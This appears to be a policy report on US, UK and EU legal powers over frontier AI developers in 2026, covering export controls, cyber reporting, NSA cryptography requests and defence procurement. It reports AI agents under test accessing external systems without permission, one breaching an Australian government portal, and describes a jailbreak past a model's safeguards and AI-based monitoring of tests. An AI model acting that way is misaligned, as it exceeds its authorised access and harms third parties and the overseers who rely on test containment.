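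These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. The reporting duty was therefore not in force when Mythos appeared.

Since 2021 CISA has also been able to subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable systems. Its scans may show that an industrial control system is open to attack but reveal only an internet address. CISA can then demand the customer's name and contact details from the provider, and must warn the customer within seven days of receiving them. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems, and the owner does not have to act on the warning. This power can help protect a particular water plant, but it would do little about a newly found flaw in software that runs on millions of machines.

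Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers that fail to comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

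These duties apply only when there is an attack or an exposed system, so none requires a developer to tell a government that its new model can find thousands of flaws. Even a software maker that received a list of such flaws from Anthropic would not have to report any of them under the Cyber Resilience Act until someone exploited it.

### Advice and testing in Britain

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. It publishes guidance, helps organisations respond to serious attacks and gives technical advice to the regulators that enforce security duties in sectors such as energy and transport. If a company ignores the NCSC, any penalty has to come from one of those regulators.

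AISI tests models partly by letting them attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's small, weakly defended range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised that range.

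The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The results therefore show fast progress over less than eight months, though not how often the models would succeed against an alert security team.

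AISI cannot delay a release in response to such a result, but its measurements can help agencies that have power over developers. CyberScoop cited AISI's estimate that open-source and foreign models were four to seven months behind the leading US ones, which suggests roughly how much time a government can gain by restricting an American model.

### Incidents during model testing

In mid-2026, AI models that several developers were testing accessed external computer systems without permission. If an employee had done this, the FBI, which leads federal investigations of computer intrusions, would have had an obvious suspect. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that one company's account would read like a confession if "employee" replaced "AI agent".

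Intent is difficult to prove in these cases. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that no person at these companies told the models to break in anywhere. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not pursue a charge under the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argued that only the first company could plead ignorance, since every later one knew what its models might do. That argument may better support a claim of recklessness, because a developer can know that a model might break out of a test without knowing that it is entering a particular computer.

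Developers largely controlled both the investigations and the public reports, according to Johnson (2026) in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. They gave outside organisations, such as the model-evaluation non-profit METR, limited access on terms the developers set. Governments could also hear about an incident late. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had breached an Australian government statistics portal in June. Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox.

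The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts, might have investigated the incidents, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. The board had examined several major breaches, although it could not compel anyone to give evidence. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a board with stronger powers. Its five members could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses as well as intrusions, but would not assign legal fault. A bipartisan bill from July would go further. It would make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, as Stan (2026) reported in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*.

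On 16 October CISA, the NSA and CAISI (which the Commerce Department had renamed to include the words "Super Intelligence") responded with voluntary guidance on testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The agencies ask developers to use independent auditors, decide in advance when to shut down a test, and avoid relying solely on other AI systems to watch the model. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that month that companies relied almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring because people could not read so much data. Following the guidance would therefore require a real change in practice, which developers can decline to make.

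### Published findings on encryption

Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so in 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published new "post-quantum" standards based on different problems. Congress made NIST responsible for civilian government's cryptographic standards in the 1980s, and many private companies also follow them. The NSA sets the requirements for classified systems.

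On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. One of its models had found a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, as well as results that supported the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged that the attack did not break the US standards but expected the attack to improve. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. The NCSC said the papers were separate from other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use.

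This went far more smoothly than the response to Mythos. NIST had written the standards and had a clear legal duty to maintain them, so nobody needed to search old statutes for a suitable power. Outside experts could read the papers and check the proofs, which made it easier to trust NIST's conclusion. This was a fairly easy test of the system, though, because the conclusion was reassuring and no agency had to stop a company from doing something.

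### Unpublished findings and the NSA

The unpublished discoveries caused much more trouble. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Its guidance told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both descriptions could be true if the danger was serious but not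 immediate, but the agencies did not explain the difference.

They also did not say which methods were affected. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST's statement seemed to address only the published lattice work. That left the NSA as the most useful technical source, even though many cryptographers distrust it. Experts tried to work out the rest from the NSA's list of methods to remove. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for secure web connections. Other experts urged calm, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) found no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled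 encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. Both companies planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously intended. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration across the economy could take down important systems, much as hurried patching can cause an outage at a bank.

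Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. The NSA was considering further rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do and let the agency see significant findings first.

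The NSA's power to issue directives covers national security systems, not mathematical research at private companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The pause is therefore an example of de facto authority. The NSA also decides which models count as covered frontier models, and a developer that hopes to sell to the government has good reason to accept the agency's requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported the government's role and said that encryption was a special case because of the state's strong interest in it.

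Some secrecy can reasonably be defended. If a model finds a practical attack on encryption that banks and hospitals use, publishing it at once would help criminals before anyone could replace the software. A pause is harder to defend. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and Wheatley reports that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. Wheatley also reports that a clearance requirement could shut foreign employees out of research they had started.

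A first look would also give the NSA a conflict of interest, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems. A flaw that threatens a hospital may also be useful for intelligence. Under the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use. Jordan Rae Kelly, a former National Security Council cyber official, told CyberScoop that a process that takes days or weeks is no longer practical when AI finds flaws in seconds and attackers use them within minutes.

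To make the NSA's requests binding, the administration would probably need another agency's powers. Reuters notes that the Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography, and it had already used its export powers against a frontier developer in June.

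## Export control: the order that took two models offline

Unlike CISA or a bank supervisor, the Commerce Department can give binding orders to almost any American company that sends goods, software or technical information abroad. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS applies through the Export Administration Regulations. These rules set out which exports need a licence. Until June 2026, BIS had used them on AI mainly to restrict the chips that train and run models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order to Anthropic as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a model.

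### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has more safeguards than Mythos 5, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

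By Friday, officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past those safeguards. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government turned to export controls after trying and failing to get Anthropic to pause the models. It is unclear how long Anthropic had to consider the request, because Reuters' source said the government contacted the company that Friday.

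The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says he gave no specific details.

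The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users that evening because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and very little time to build one. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a "foreign person" in export law is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes, while Anthropic describes an order that took effect immediately. BIS can impose civil penalties even for unintentional violations, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

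It could in theory have applied for licences. But under the rule that Lutnick cited, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Applicants must also describe any military-intelligence use they know of, a requirement with little relevance to a Canadian hospital that wants to check its software.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 remained restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, because Anthropic could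 identify every organisation on a short list but not every member of the public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk of the models reaching a forbidden user. His letter also listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

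Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards normally block. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety.

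Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model found a few flaws, which Anthropic described as minor and already known. For one of them, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

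The government has not published its evidence, so Anthropic's account is hard to check. It has some outside support. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a security researcher who saw Amazon's work and described it as defensive research rather than a jailbreak. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce found the safeguards inadequate even though its own experts thought well of them.

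Amazon's technique exposed only routine abilities, but officials could still have reasonably worried that a related technique might expose more. Fable's safeguards limit what the public can do with a model that Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually.

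Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, describes the disagreement as one between two standards. A government using an incremental-risk standard restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic's tests are a strong argument under that standard. A government using a capability-based standard can restrict a model for having a dangerous ability, even if other models share it. The capability-based standard is easier to apply and lets a government act before an ability spreads, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. Commerce has never stated which standard it used. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to justify under either standard.

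A ban on foreigners is also an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same technique. The ban would fit better with concern about espionage. Hoefer cites a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this with the company.

### The two powers Lutnick cited

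Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which is part of the 2018 Act, and section 744.22(b) of the regulations.

Congress wrote section 4817 to deal with new technologies not yet on BIS's control list. Subsection (a) requires the President to lead a continuing process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The process must include public notice and comment. Subsection (b)(1), in the text published by FindLaw, requires the Commerce Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary may do so temporarily, for example "by informing a person that a license is required".

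These words help Commerce because they show that Congress expected it to use is-informed letters for new technology. But they allow such letters only for technology identified through the process in subsection (a). Four members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process before restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He explained that State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications but do not need to approve is-informed letters. His answer covers how BIS normally sends these letters, but not whether anyone had identified frontier models under subsection (a).

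BIS has controlled other new technologies more openly. In September 2024 it published an interim final rule restricting worldwide exports of quantum computers, advanced chip-making equipment and some 3D-printing technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Implements Export Controls on Critical Tech to Protect National Security*. The rule took effect quickly, but any company could read it and comment.

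Section 744.22 covers any item subject to the regulations, even if it is not on the control list, so BIS did not have to put frontier models through the identification process or list them before using it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* has a much narrower purpose, which is to keep American technology away from foreign military intelligence organisations, such as Russia's GRU. It names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers a small group of countries under tighter restrictions, including Iran and North Korea. Under paragraph (b), BIS can require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to these users.

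Commerce could argue that every export of Fable 5 carried this risk, because Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities and a GRU officer could open an account from France or Brazil. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its finding. But the argument about unknown users would apply to any useful software that a company sells online to strangers, and the rule's list of countries would mean very little. It is an even weaker justification for banning Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

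### Model weights

Both powers apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers, so Commerce also needed to show that Anthropic was exporting something. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call such a release a *deemed export*, because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. If a chip company in Texas shows an Indian engineer a secret manufacturing process, it may need the same licence it would need to email the process to India.

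In these rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Source code is the text that programmers write, while object code is the version that a computer runs. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, so a company can let a foreign employee in the United States use a finished program without making a deemed export. Sending object code abroad is still an export.

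Model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training, fit these definitions best. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. If Anthropic moved the weights of Mythos 5 to a server in London, it would be sending them out of the country. If it gave them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco, it would probably be making a deemed export. The Biden administration classed the weights of the most advanced closed models as technology when it put them on the control list in January 2025. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule and not enforce it. A lawyer could object that weights are more like object code, since computers can run them but people cannot read them.

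Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the export regulations don't cover unclassified technology or software that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. This exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic has never published the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so it could not use this exemption.

But controlling the weights would not have achieved what Commerce wanted. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, because the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. The control would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, possibly including people it needed to fix the jailbreak, as Rozenshtein points out. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) estimates that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading AI companies were born abroad. That figure overstates the effect of the order,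 since many are now citizens or permanent residents.

### What a model writes

A model's answers do reach its customers, and some answers could be controlled technology, such as, in Rozenshtein's example, information needed to develop software for cyberattacks. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export law already covers such answers, because the danger is the same whether a person or a machine produced the information. It reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several types of military equipment, without jailbreaks. Each model produced information, on at least one type of equipment, that was probably subject to the separate export rules for weapons. The testers did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, so the results do not show how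 useful the information would be.

The same article argues that the developer is the exporter, since it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply. The developer might still be liable even if a user jailbroke the model. If BIS adopted this view, developers would find it hard to comply, because experts can spend hours deciding whether one document is controlled, and the answer may depend on the reader's nationality, which a model cannot verify.

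The exemption for published material would cover many of a model's answers, because models often repeat what is already on public websites. It would not cover instructions that a model can put together from scattered facts, because nobody has published those instructions and a private answer to one customer is not a publication.

This theory could justify controls on particular kinds of answers, but Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole. He did not identify any controlled product that Fable 5 could help someone develop. Harvard Law Review adds that most of the answers did not exist when he signed the letter, and BIS does not normally treat the possibility of obtaining technology as a release of it. To ban all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which depends on the disputed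 facts about the jailbreak.

### Remote access

Most people use a frontier model by sending it a question over the internet. If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a website's code, the model runs on a server in the United States and only the answer goes to Canada. The programmer never sees the model's weights or source code.

BIS has long treated this kind of use as a service that export rules do not cover. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely was not an export if the provider did not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June and that companies widely rely on them. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that a foreign person's "potential access" to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. If using Fable 5 reveals none of it, the deemed-export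 rule does not apply to a foreign customer in Chicago. The argument that the customer in Toronto receives an export under the ordinary definition is not much stronger, since Anthropic sends an answer across the border but keeps the model in the United States.

Commerce's best reply is that customers can learn enough from a model's answers to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. On this view, a rival could obtain much of what makes the technology valuable without seeing the weights.

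Harvard Law Review answers by comparing a model's answers to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, an answer should not be treated as the model that produced it just because distillation is possible. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary customers but weaker for someone who sends millions of systematic questions, because that person is extracting the model's abilities. Commerce could have written a narrower order against such customers, and Anthropic could have complied with it without cutting off the programmer in Toronto.

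Harvard Law Review also considers the exemption for published material a plausible defence for Anthropic. The regulation gives subscriptions that anyone can buy as an example of publication, and almost anyone could subscribe to Fable 5. But Fable 5 subscribers never receive the model itself, unlike journal subscribers, who receive the articles. The exemption fits Mythos 5 even less well, because only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic's stronger argument is that it exported nothing to these customers.

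Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible and the facts murky, while Harvard Law Review found the legal basis "novel and uncertain". They differ partly because Rozenshtein published on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg made the letter public, and had to guess which powers Lutnick was using. He was also comparing the order with the Defense Department's earlier supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic, which he considered legally dubious. The two largely agree on remote access, because Rozenshtein also thought it far from clear that using a model was an export. Commerce probably had the authority to restrict the weights and perhaps some answers, but its case was weakest for ordinary remote use, the main activity the order stopped.

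### Sanctions and other possible powers

The Treasury's sanctions office might have seemed a better choice because it would not have needed to prove that Anthropic was releasing technology. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners, including services. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

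However, the Act bars the President from restricting "informational materials", such as books and films. Congress added this protection, known as the Berman Amendment, to keep sanctions from blocking the exchange of ideas. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on it when they stopped the Commerce Department from restricting the video app TikTok. Anthropic could have argued that a model's answers deserve the same protection. The Treasury could have replied that Fable 5 generates each answer on request, and its rules do not protect material that does not exist when the parties make their deal. A court would still have had to decide a new question. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

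Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order on technology supply chains, was another possibility. It lets the Commerce Department block transactions involving technology from "foreign adversaries". But its purpose is to protect American networks from foreign products that might make them less secure, so using it to keep an American product away from foreigners would have reversed that purpose.

BIS also had a more suitable tool in its own regulations, a temporary control-list category called 0Y521 that lets it restrict a new item while it works out a permanent rule. In January 2020 BIS used it for software that automatically analyses satellite and aerial images with neural networks. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do the same for frontier models once it has decided which technical features concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence. This would not settle whether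 remote access is an export, and officials might have needed more than three days to write a workable definition.

### The lawsuit, Congress and BIS's next steps

Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion has employees in Canada and said the shutdown disrupted its business every day. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials. The last argument may have limited force because the Berman Amendment limits the emergency powers Act, while Lutnick relied on the export statute.

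The government withdrew the controls a week later, which made a ruling less likely. Courts usually dismiss a case when the government cancels the order in dispute, but they can continue if the government could easily issue the same order again. Lutnick reserved the right to do so, which would help Legion argue that its case should continue. There has been no public report of a ruling on whether the June letter was lawful.

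Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Besides the identification process, they asked what evidence supported the claimed risk of military-intelligence use, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers. They wanted a reply by 26 June. Commerce first eased the controls that day.

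A bill pending in Congress at the end of June could settle part of the legal question. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, five months before the order, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of technology subject to export rules. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown see the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency already claims. Even if the bill becomes law, BIS will need a standard for deciding which models are dangerous enough to restrict.

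At his July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier model releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He pointed to the voluntary process in the June executive order as the current framework. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

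Commerce has not announced a rule on access to frontier models since then, and no second letter to a model developer has become public. No report links an export order to OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6. But BIS does not normally publish is-informed letters, and the public learned of the June letter only because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained a copy.

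## Defence procurement: contract terms and exclusion of suppliers

A government can influence an AI developer by being its customer. It can put conditions in a contract, exclude a company that rejects them and, in the United States, sometimes order a company to sell to it. It can do all of this without a mandate to regulate AI. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules on public contracts from notice and comment, although a separate law requires a comment period for many procurement regulations. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

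In the best-known use of these powers against a frontier developer, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use the company's Claude models. The designation was not a response to a surprising new capability. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March 2026, five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### The dispute over permitted uses

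US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department signed a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, with the company. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were in place when the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

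That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

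Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which are both defence contractors, from supplying Anthropic with computing power, and the company might have struggled to run its models for any customer.

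Hegseth's formal decision the following week relied on two statutes. The department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

### Kaspersky and the two exclusion statutes

Congress passed the older statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry gave enemies opportunities to tamper with military systems. The statute let the Defense Department exclude risky suppliers, but civilian agencies had no equivalent.

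In 2017, US officials feared that Russia could use antivirus software from the Moscow company Kaspersky Lab to spy on federal networks. Antivirus programs need deep access to a computer's files, and officials thought Russian law could force the company to help. In September the Department of Homeland Security issued a binding operational directive that gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products and 90 days to start removing them. In December Congress banned Kaspersky by name across the federal government, including in national security systems, which such directives don't cover.

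Kaspersky sued, arguing that the ban was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the claim in November 2018 because it considered the ban a way to protect networks, not a punishment. Passing a new statute for each risky supplier was still slow. In December 2018, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which created a council that can recommend exclusions across government. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the same Act, gives each agency head a separate power to exclude suppliers.

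| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense or the head of a military department | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology, for example to deny its use |
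| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress; the statute requires none to the supplier | To Congress and the supplier; the supplier can respond before the decision, or afterwards in urgent cases |
| What the exclusion covers | Technology for national security systems, including work by subcontractors | The agency's information technology more broadly, including work by subcontractors |
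| Court review | Federal trial courts, as in Anthropic's California case | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Neither statute allows a Defense Secretary to stop other agencies from buying a product or defence contractors from using it in unrelated work. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, so two courts reviewed largely the same decision.

### The California ruling

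Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation in March, along with the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She cancelled the designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it, as Gellis and Masnick (2026) report on the technology site Techdirt.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote it on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic provided evidence that it could do neither. It delivers a finished model, which runs on systems Anthropic cannot access, and the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government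 did not rebut this evidence, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and that national security did not justify such retaliation. She also found that they had violated the Fifth Amendment by penalising the company without first giving it a hearing. She held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, and that Hegseth's ban on all business with the company went beyond the statute.

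The department's conduct made its case harder to believe. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said he thought they were "very close". An official who expected sabotage would be unlikely to keep negotiating over a few sentences of the contract.

Lin wrote that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, so her ruling does not force it to buy Claude. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, notes in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that she rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his authority.

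### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the military's judgement, and in April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, the judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

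On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. They read "manipulate" in its ordinary sense of skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" in its ordinary sense of declining to allow something. Under those definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply-chain risk even if it does so openly and for good reasons.

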